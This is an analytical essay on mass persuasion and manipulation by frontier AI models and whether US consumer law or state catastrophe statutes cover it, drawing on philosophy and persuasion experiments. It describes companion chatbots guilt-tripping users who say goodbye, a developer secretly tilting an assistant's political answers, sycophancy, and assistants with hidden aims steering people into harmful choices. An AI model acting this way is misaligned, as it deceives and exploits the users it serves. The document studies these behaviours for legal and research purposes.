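# Mass persuasion and manipulation by frontier AI models, between catastrophe law and consumer law

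## The question, the two bodies of law and four test cases

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable yet developed. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and companies also build them into online shops, companion apps and software for political campaigns. Laws in California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above that threshold at a handful and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

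People who talk with frontier AI models sometimes change their beliefs or find that they want to keep talking. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions by communicating with them, whether or not the means are fair. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes much of AI's influence on people as benign or even beneficial, such as when a chatbot argues someone out of a conspiracy theory. It also lists manipulation (roughly, influence that hides its aim or exploits a weakness in how a person decides) among the risks of malicious use, in the same chapter as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

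A salesperson or a campaign volunteer can talk to a few dozen people a day. A model can talk with one lonely person or with most of an electorate. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users when Bengio and colleagues wrote, up from 200 million a year earlier, and a change the developer makes to the model can reach all of them at once. So a persuasive model might cheat one customer, but it might also shift the beliefs or habits of a whole population so slightly that hardly anyone notices the change in themselves. American consumer law deals with cheated customers, and three states have recently passed statutes on AI disasters. A slow, small change across a population resembles neither kind of harm and may fall outside both bodies of law.

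### What the two bodies of law are for

Consumer law protects people in their dealings with businesses. Sellers usually know more about a product than buyers do, and the law limits how they can use that advantage, for example by forbidding them to lie. The central federal provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the FTC enforces and which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" conduct (FTC, 2026). The states have their own consumer statutes, and their attorneys general have begun to use them against AI developers. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general, from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, announced suits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The suits are separate but coordinated, and they share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states accuse the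 company of harming children and deceiving adults in a reckless pursuit of profit (Phillips, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, 2026).

The catastrophe statutes are much younger. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed in the summer with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template that requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report on new models before release and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Catastrophic risk means, in short, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage,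 from a single incident of a listed kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions consumer protection once in its findings, but the dangers it names are AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act, which targets catastrophic harm, with most state laws and bills on AI, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

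OpenAI has already moved persuasion from its list of catastrophic dangers to its ordinary rules for customers. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how it monitors its models for potentially catastrophic abilities. In April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), the company said it would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. It would rely instead on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations. The experts Goldman and Kahn interviewed disagreed about the change. An anonymous safety researcher found it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than risks such as help with a chemical attack. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake, given how persuasive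 the models were becoming. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought persuasion might now count as a matter for society and its regulators. If it does, regulators need a law that applies to it.

### Four test cases

Four invented cases, each with close relatives in the news, make the question concrete.

The *sales case* has one victim. A man tells a retailer's chatbot that he has slept badly since a burglary on his street. The chatbot keeps bringing the conversation back to the burglary and hurries him into buying an expensive alarm that barely works. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested something milder. Chatbots pushed sponsored books, and 61.2% of shoppers picked one, compared with 22.4% of those using an ordinary search page. The trouble in the sales case is that the chatbot uses the man's anxiety and that the alarm barely works.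 Selling through a chatbot is not wrong in itself. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) cites a retail platform where a chatbot raised sales by 16.3% while return rates and ratings got no worse.

In the *companion case*, millions of people use an app whose chatbot plays the part of a friend or partner. The company tunes the chatbot to keep people talking, and as a result it discourages them from leaving. A user who types "good night" gets another question or a message about how lonely the chatbot will be. Most users lose an occasional hour, and some see less of their friends. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) documents such tactics in real apps, including Replika and Character.ai. Coders sorted the apps' manipulative replies to simulated users into six types. One type makes users feel that they are leaving too soon, and another implies that leaving harms the chatbot emotionally.

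Real companion services also face much graver allegations. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office, describes a 2024 lawsuit alleging that Character.AI's chatbots contributed to a child's suicide. Several states then opened investigations. The companion test case leaves out any death in order to focus on the gradual effect on ordinary users.

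In the *tilted-assistant case*, the developer of a widely used assistant has a view on one political question, such as rent control, and would like the public to share it. It adjusts the model so that answers on rent control slightly favor one side, and it tells nobody. Everything the assistant writes is true, but it gives the evidence for that side first and at greater length, and it omits much of what the other side would bring up. Such a tilt would matter because people ask AI for help with political choices. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters in the midterm elections who had AI research their ballots and even decide whom to vote for. In a policy statement proposed on 1 July 2026 (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026), the FTC argued that companies that distort their systems'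 outputs for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers.

The last case is the *campaign case*. In the final weeks of a close election, a political group uses persuasive AI agents to win over undecided voters. The agents text the voters, answer their objections at any hour and tailor arguments to each person. The group sells nothing, and the voters are not its customers. Campaigns did much of this in 2026. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), they gave agents campaign-approved material and let them hold thousands of conversations a day, in some cases to change voters' minds.

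How well such a campaign works depends on its reach, the number of people it could influence, and its uptake, the share of them who engage. A campaign can have wide reach but low uptake. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political reports 2.5 million messages sent in 2026 and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred messages.

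### The argument for a gap

Someone who thinks that a harm falls between the two bodies of law could argue as follows.

1. Frontier models measurably change people's beliefs and habits.
2. The effect grows with use and with reach, and it has no natural threshold.
3. Consumer law sees only particular wrongs to particular people.
4. The catastrophe statutes see only sudden physical or financial disasters.
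5. The harm to society is more than the sum of the individually actionable wrongs.

Therefore neither body of law covers that harm.

The conclusion depends as much on the claims about the world as on the claims about the law. A critic could accept the first four premises but reject the fifth, arguing that consumer law deals with everything that matters if officials apply it often enough, one wrong at a time. The conclusion is also narrow, because other rules cover some of the same conduct. For example, NPR reported that campaigns in California and North Dakota have to tell people in the first message that they are texting with a virtual assistant.

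To test whether models change beliefs, researchers typically ask people how far they agree with a statement, let some of them talk with a model, and then compare their answers with those of a control group. The result is a *point shift*, the average change in agreement on a scale of 0 to 100 relative to the control group. This measures how much a model can influence people who have agreed to sit and read. Field studies are needed to measure its influence outside the laboratory, where people ignore messages and also hear from the other side. Dependence is reliance on an AI system that its user finds hard to reduce and that displaces the user's own judgement or relationships. It develops slowly, so researchers have to follow users for weeks or months and record how long they talk with the system, whom else they see and whether they manage to cut down.

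The second premise makes one claim about growth and another about thresholds. To assess growth, it is useful to compare long with short exposure and stronger with weaker models; Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1.8 percentage points more persuasion for every tenfold increase in training compute. Figures on reach help only alongside figures on uptake, because getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it. The threshold claim depends on how harm rises with use. If harm stayed near zero up to some level of use and then jumped, legislators could write that level into a statute, but if it rises smoothly, any line they draw will be somewhat arbitrary.

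No experiment can settle what the law covers, so the evidence for premises 3 and 4 is the text of the statutes, court decisions, complaints filed by attorneys general and what agencies publish about their own powers. The word "particular" in the premise about consumer law needs care, because an attorney general who sues OpenAI is not acting for one buyer. The word "sudden" in the premise about the catastrophe statutes also needs care, because a reader has to check whether months of persuasion could ever count as a single incident. The reader also has to check whether anything that persuasion damages counts as injury or property.

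A numerical example illustrates the idea behind the fifth premise. If a million people vote and one candidate is ahead by 5,000, the rival wins if 2,501 of that candidate's supporters switch. None of the 2,501 has suffered a loss that a court could value in money, and many of them might stand by the switch after learning how it came about. The other 997,499 voters still get a different government. Political scientists can study whether such switches last until polling day, and whether the agents of two rival campaigns cancel each other out. Surveys can track public trust in sources of information, which Bengio and colleagues think manipulative content could erode if it spreads. But part of the premise is a judgement that surveys can't settle. Campaigns have always tried to win people over, so anyone defending the premise has to explain why changing 2,501 minds with true statements would harm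 society rather than be a normal part of an election.

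## Persuasion, manipulation, deception and dependence

Whether 2,501 changed votes amount to a harm depends partly on how the campaign changed them. Few people object to a canvasser who gives honest reasons, but nearly everyone objects to one who lies about the date of the election. Much of what AI models do to their users falls between these cases, and the objectionable part is usually called manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what that word means, which matters to anyone who wants to use it in a statute.

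### Four notions that overlap

*Rational persuasion* is persuasion by honest reasons that the person can inspect and reject. The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds that the persuader's goals must be transparent.

Under the DeepMind definition, *manipulation* means deliberately bypassing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead emphasises influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The two definitions usually agree, but they can differ when someone recognises a guilt trip and gives in anyway. That can be manipulation under the DeepMind definition but probably isn't under the report's, because the person was aware of what was happening.

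*Deception*, in the ordinary sense, is deliberately causing someone to believe something false. Lying is the simplest method, but true statements can also deceive. A seller who truthfully says that nobody has ever returned a certain alarm, but does not mention that nobody has ever bought one, deceives without lying. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. The test in consumer law is whether a practice is likely to mislead, regardless of the seller's intent.

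*Dependence* is reliance that a user finds hard to reduce. It is a condition, whereas persuasion, manipulation and deception are ways of influencing someone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an emotional form that involves craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission and habits such as self-deception. Cognitive offloading (handing a mental task to a machine, as people do with arithmetic) and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and discount evidence against it) are milder, but both can contribute to dependence. Dependence requires neither manipulation nor deception. A student who lets an honest assistant plan every essay may find after two years that planning one alone has become very hard.

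### Four tests for manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with Irving, who has tried to change Tonya's plans by giving her reasons and failed. He might now charm her, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or pick out something she fears about her plan and make the fear worse. People commonly call all of these tactics manipulation. A good definition would explain why, without also covering influence that nobody minds.

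One influential test for manipulation is whether the influence is hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. Other philosophers require only that the intention be hidden. Othello, for example, knows that Iago is advising him but thinks he does it out of friendship. But a lot of manipulation is open. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and neither do friends who press someone to smoke. A defender of the test can reply that people who notice the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration, and that if they give in, they have acted on a bad reason. That reply is more convincing for the first request than for the hundredth, because nagging works by wearing people down.

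Other definitions start from the idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Taken literally, this describes subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes the viewer want a Coke. Almost no real influence works like that, and none of Irving's tactics does, since Tonya keeps thinking throughout. If the definition instead covers every non-rational influence, it includes graphic smoking warnings and even dressing up for a job interview. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) took a middle course, calling a statement or action manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. What counts as manipulation then depends almost entirely on the meaning of "sufficiently". Barnhill (2016) questioned this account in a commentary that discussed, among other topics, the manipulation of responses that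 people properly have without deliberating.

Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, reverses the idea. He thinks manipulators use a person's reasoning to undermine that person's efforts to respond to their actual reasons. This better describes what a chatbot might do, because a chatbot works mostly through arguments. But it is useful only to someone who can say which reasons a person actually has.

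Work on AI often defines manipulation as exploiting a weakness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes it as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements. This definition fits guilt trips and nagging well. It fits less well with an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer brings him in, and the psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him. He seems to have manipulated her, though her judgement was sound. The definition may also be too broad. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level takes advantage of customers' inattention, and philosophers still argue about whether that is manipulation.

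Finally, manipulation can be defined by whose interests the influence serves. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, defines it as steering people in ways that primarily serve the system or its designer and not the user's considered interests. Lawyers may like this test because courts are used to asking who lost by a transaction, but it can miss manipulation that helps someone and wrongly include honest persuasion that serves the persuader. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but begins to waver, and Irving guilt-trips her into staying away. He has done her good and helped her do what she had already decided to do, but most people would still say he manipulated her. A shopkeeper who honestly praises an overpriced coat serves himself without manipulating anyone.

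Rudinow's solution was a two-part definition: a manipulator either deceives people or plays on a supposed weakness. Definitions of this kind cover most ordinary cases, but they don't explain what the two parts have in common. Robert Noggle answers that both work by inducing a mistake. Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation has no strict definition and is instead a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, lack of transparency and unwanted effects on the target. These features come in degrees and no particular set of them is essential, so there is no sharp boundary between manipulative and acceptable influence. Cohen's account is probably the most accurate description of how people use the word, but also the hardest of the three to write into law.

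### Hard cases

Some cases that were marginal in the philosophical debate are common with AI models, such as the one-sided selection of true facts. A defence lawyer selects facts this way openly, and jurors discount what they hear because they know whose side the lawyer is on. Users don't discount what they hear from an assistant they believe is neutral. Noggle argued in an early paper that attention can go wrong just as belief can, when a person dwells too much on something that matters less to the choice. By that standard, a skewed selection of facts can be manipulative. It is also deceptive if the developer intends people to think the evidence mostly points one way when it doesn't.

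A different problem arises when a model makes so many true claims that no listener can check them all. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and others in which the amount of factual detail in a model's replies did more to persuade people than personalisation or model size. Rational persuasion is supposed to rely on facts, but a voter who receives thirty statistics in two minutes can't check every one. Textbooks also contain more claims than a reader can check, but nobody calls them manipulative, because editors and reviewers have vetted them and readers can stop to look something up.

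So the number of claims can't be the whole problem. Negligence may also be part of it. Michael Klenk, who treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, says a manipulator disregards whether a method of influence reveals reasons to the target. A developer who trains a model to pile up facts because this persuades people, and never checks whether they understand any of them, would fit that description even if every fact were correct.

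Flattery raises the question of consent because people like it. Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with its users and praise them. In a *Science* paper reported on by Columbia Journalism Review, users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the models that gave them again. Whether flattery is objectionable depends partly on what the user asked for. Someone who wants cheering up before an exam, and gets it, has no complaint, but someone who sincerely asks whether a bad business plan is sound, and gets praise for it, has received a false answer. Even then, people may want one thing in the moment and another on reflection, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that training a model to protect users' wellbeing means balancing the two.

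People's approval of an influence, even years later, does not necessarily excuse it, because the influence can itself produce the approval. A user whom a chatbot has slowly made suspicious of friends may be glad to have become more wary. Sylvie Delacroix takes this worry further in *Below Belief*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Delacroix on Conversational AI and Receptivity to Emergent Salience* (2026). She wants to protect the ability to notice that something matters when nothing in one's habits marks it as significant. A chatbot with a memory answers people according to their profiles. A user whose record covers only football and tax will get more of both, and may lose the ability to notice when anything else matters. This can happen without changing any of the user's beliefs, and the user may be proud of the result.

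Delacroix accepts that persuasion trials would not detect this harm, which makes her claim hard to confirm or refute. The nearest evidence comes from a study of two weeks of real conversations, reported in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. A condensed user profile in the model's memory increased agreeableness the most. But a model can agree too readily without narrowing what its user is able to notice.

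Manipulation can also be unintended. Suppose a program tries out many versions of an app's notifications and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention. It could easily settle on messages that would count as manipulative if a person had written them. Similarly, training methods that reward a model for answers people approve of may also reward it for manipulating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible responses. One could say that manipulation doesn't require intention, that it does and so these programs don't manipulate, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". One could also ask whether the designers took enough care to avoid it.

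The question about designers is the most promising for legal purposes, because courts regularly decide whether a company took reasonable care and could do so here without settling whether a model has intentions. Akbulut and colleagues include the word "deliberately" in their definition of manipulation, but their measurements don't depend on intention. They count manipulative cues in a model's replies, including in conversations where they gave the model a covert goal but didn't tell it to use such cues.

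### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can harm people. *Process harm* lies in how a person is influenced. Manipulation subverts the person's own deliberation, and on this view it does so whether or not it succeeds. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the manipulation changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) had drawn a similar distinction in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, between the economic damage from online manipulation and what they considered its deeper harm, to individual autonomy.

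Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. A guilt trip that fails causes only process harm. Someone who follows honest advice to buy a share loses money if the share then collapses, though nobody influenced them unfairly. Dependence on an honest assistant is also a bad outcome of a fair process.

A legislator has to decide whether to regulate the process of influence or its outcomes. Under a rule about process, testers could check a model's replies before release, without waiting for a victim. But they would need a usable definition of manipulation, and the rule would forbid the guilt trip that kept Tonya away from her abuser. A rule about outcomes largely avoids the problem of definition, but it requires an injury, usually of some minimum size, and proof that the influence caused it. If ten million people each lose an hour, none of them has lost enough to sue over.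 Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society.

A legislator also cannot count on one kind of harm to predict the other. In the DeepMind experiments, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often manipulation succeeded. A statute can require both a bad technique and a bad result, as the EU's ban on manipulative AI does by requiring significant harm, but it then applies to fewer cases than a rule that requires only one of them.

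Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a test that judges AI influence by its outcome, without requiring proof that anyone was harmed. The test, DeliberationBench, compares how AI models shift people's opinions with how opinions shift when people deliberate together in a democratic setting. This suits political questions, where it is hard to say who has suffered a loss. However, a model could still score well by tricking people into the views they would have reached by deliberating.

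### The test cases under the definitions

| Case | Hidden aim? | Exploited weakness? | Impaired reasoning? | Against the person's interests? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | No | Yes, fear after the burglary | Yes, through fear and hurry | Yes | If the chatbot implies that the alarm works well |
| Companion | Partly | Yes, guilt and loneliness | To some extent | Slightly for most users, seriously for some | Of users who believe the chatbot will be lonely |
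| Tilted assistant | Yes | Perhaps, trust in a neutral source | Yes, through selection | Unclear | Yes, about the balance of the evidence |
| Campaign | Not if the texts name the group | Depends on the tailoring | Not necessarily | Unclear | No, if the arguments are honest |

Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, observes that people dealing with a used-car salesman know about the profit motive and can walk away. The man in the sales case also knows that the retailer's chatbot is there to sell him something, but it still manipulates him by exploiting his fear. A law limited to hidden influence would therefore not cover one of the clearest cases of manipulation.

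In the companion case, the company hides its motive, which is to keep people talking, behind a message about the chatbot's loneliness. Sunstein, in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), gives engaging people with social media "for hours and hours and hours" as an example of what manipulation can do. Next Big Idea Club's *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, a summary of Sunstein's recent book, also counts services that are easy to join and exhausting to cancel as manipulation. The goodbye messages similarly make it harder to leave, but by appealing to emotion. Of the four cases, only this one involves dependence, and only for some users.

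The tilted assistant deceives people about the balance of the evidence, but it may leave no individual worse off. If the developer is right about rent control, some users will end up with more accurate opinions. The objection is almost entirely to how the assistant influences users.

In the campaign case, agents that answer a voter's objections with honest arguments are practising rational persuasion, however many voters they reach. They would fail a stricter standard from the political theorist Keith Dowding, under which democratic persuaders may not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. A group that sends a religious argument to one voter and a secular argument to another, and believes neither, breaks that rule, as do a great many human campaigns. Any harm peculiar to the campaign case must therefore come from something other than the method, perhaps its scale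 or one side's ability to afford far more of it.

### Whether the line is too contested for law

A sceptic may say that if philosophers can't agree on what manipulation is, companies can't be expected to know when they have broken a law against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that manipulative outputs are also difficult to identify in practice, and that measures against them would probably also limit useful applications in education, emotional support and commerce.

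Sunstein favours legal protection against manipulation but admits that it is difficult. In *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), he proposed starting with a ban on the most egregious instances, including some that may not count as fraud or deception. He has since argued that an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. Barnhill similarly suggests identifying the specific feature that people object to and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. For example, a legislature could forbid companion apps from guilt-tripping users who say goodbye, without using the word "manipulation" in the law.

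Courts also have long experience with undue influence, a concept that is about as vague. It lets a judge set aside a contract or a will if someone used a position of trust or power to overcome another person's judgement, even without lying. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, a California case from 1966, school officials visited a teacher who had just been arrested, questioned and released on bail, and who had not slept for about forty hours. They urged him to resign at once, and he did. The appeals court let him try to undo the resignation. It listed signs of excessive persuasion, such as an unusual time or place, insistence on finishing immediately and the absence of independent advisers, and looked for several of them together. This is close to Cohen's picture of manipulation as a cluster of features. A judge applying the list to the sales case would notice the hurry and the absence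 of anyone else to ask.

The comparison is weaker for a rule that developers must follow in advance. Judges in undue influence cases look back at one transaction and can hear from the people involved. A developer has to decide how a model will behave in hundreds of millions of conversations, and must leave most of the checking to software. A cautious company with only a list of warning signs might block a lot of harmless encouragement. The doctrine's usual remedy is to undo a transaction, which would refund the man who bought the alarm. But users of the tilted assistant have made no transaction with its developer that a court could undo, and a court can't let the voters in the campaign case vote again because an argument swayed them.

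## How much AI models persuade, in experiments and outside them

Experiments leave little doubt that a frontier model can change the views of people who agree to talk with it for 15 minutes. In 2026, models did this better than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The evidence from real elections is more limited, and much of it concerns voters who never replied.

### Models against expert human persuaders

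*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier models with people who had strong incentives to persuade better than the models. Its four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

Three of the experiments were about political attitudes. Participants rated one of ten positions on British policy before and after exchanging messages for a median of 14 minutes with a human persuader or a model. Software matched the pairs at random, and participants were not told whether their partner was a human or a model. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The persuading models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

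| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their point shift | The models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semifinalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

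The models moved people by about 13 points on average, for example from 40 to 53. Among participants who at first opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions that everyone would argue for, were paid to research them for an average of eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. None of the debaters matched the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and the best was 4 points below the models.

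The setting may have favoured the models. All the conversations were in writing, between strangers, and the humans could not paste in text they had prepared. A doctor writing to a patient, or someone writing to a friend, might persuade much better than a debater writing to a stranger.

Participants also didn't know when they were talking with a machine, but telling them might not have made them harder to persuade. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, using a chatbot that argued for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. It introduced itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI, and it persuaded both groups equally well. A law that only makes chatbots identify themselves may therefore do little to make them less persuasive.

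### Where the advantage came from

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters. They invited 43 of them back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but they were only about 1 point more persuasive, which could have been chance. The models' lead was 6.0 points when measured within the first experiment alone and 4.1 points in the second.

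Limiting the models' length and speed worked much better. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points.

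The most likely explanation is the amount of information. An unconstrained model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for a constrained one. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much each group persuaded people. After controlling for this number, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and models. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. The constraint lowered their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their sense of being understood by only about 7.

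The models led because they could present more of a case before the conversation ended. Their lead doesn't seem to rest on charm or hidden insight into the listener, since human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who had relied on facts. Training can't give people the models' ability, because nobody can type 294 words in a second. A manipulation rule that banned guilt trips would leave this advantage intact. A cap on length and speed would remove it, but would also spoil assistants for everyone who wants a full answer.

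The evidence on the number of claims is weaker than the evidence on the constraint. The researchers changed message length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Longer messages also contain more of everything, not only claims. In a statistical comparison, though, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list is also more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular person, as when a tenant ignores five arguments about construction but responds to the sixth, about eviction. In both cases, people could be responding rationally to reasons. But they may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of the claims. Persuading them this way would be closer to exploiting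 a weakness. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which counts against the explanation that people were weighing the claims carefully. Participants were also almost no more likely to think that their partner had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of the claims was inaccurate. They were paid to take part and had no time to check anything, so these results may be a poor guide to how they read when something is at stake. Still, accuracy in such conversations seems to depend far more on whoever builds and instructs the model than on the person reading.

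*Language models are persuasive* (Stafford, 2025) describes an earlier study in *Science*, also led by Hackenburg, that tested how different models and prompting strategies affected the political attitudes of British adults. The study covered 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Post-training (further training of an existing model, in this case to make it more persuasive) increased persuasion by up to 51%, and changes to the prompt by up to 27%.

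The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. A campaign that wants only to win people over could therefore spread falsehoods without asking the model for them. Part of the reported growth in persuasion as models improve comes from choices about training and instructions, which a developer could make differently.

### Comparison with advertising, and persistence

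Whether 13 points is a lot depends on what a campaign could do without AI. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment comparing chatbots with video, which had 5,198 American participants, a chatbot built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a three-minute film of a teacher talking about undocumented students. In their second, a newer model was no more persuasive than ordinary 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

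Later models have done better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two experiments in which seven frontier models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements on two issues. The models were markedly more persuasive when they argued for a policy (the Democratic position) than against it. An effect measured on one side of an issue may therefore not hold for the other.

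Those experiments measured opinions about policies, while a 2025 study in *Nature* by Lin and others measured preferences between candidates. Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with an AI that argued for a candidate in an upcoming national election. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. In the summary by Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind, the AI persuaded voters by giving relevant facts and evidence, which agrees with Hackenburg's results.

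Most of the persuasive effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the three political experiments answered, typically ten months after their conversation. The models' effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. More of the effect remains after shorter periods. Chen and colleagues measured an effect of 0.36 on a five-point scale immediately after the chatbot conversation and 0.21 five weeks later (about 9 and 5 points on a scale of 0 to 100).

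This decay may not matter much for an election, because a campaign only needs the effect to last until people vote. It matters more for claims about lasting changes in a population's beliefs. Little of a single conversation's effect remains after a year, so lasting change would probably require repeated conversations, and nobody has yet shown whether their effects accumulate.

People also acted on what the models told them, at least when little was at stake. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or with a model that discussed something else. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and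 Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on donations.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, doubts that decisions about fractions of a pound tell us much about real donations. That seems right about the amounts, since someone who gives away 20 pence of a bonus they have just received may well refuse a monthly payment. But the comparison with canvassers is harder to dismiss, because they were asking for the same small sums.

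### Steering people towards worse choices

In all of these experiments the models argued openly for a position, but in the sales case the chatbot pushes something bad for the customer while appearing to help. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied roughly this situation with 233 people. Participants considered imaginary decisions about purchases or about emotional matters such as resolving a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One group consulted a neutral assistant, a second consulted an assistant with a hidden aim, and a third consulted an assistant with both a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

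People switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial decisions with the manipulative assistants, and in 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the paper's results and abstract give different figures). For emotional decisions, the rates were about 42% with either manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. The list of tactics made no difference to these rates. Most participants rated the manipulative assistants as helpful, although in the financial scenarios 13% of those whose manipulative assistant lacked the list and 29% of those whose assistant had it mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

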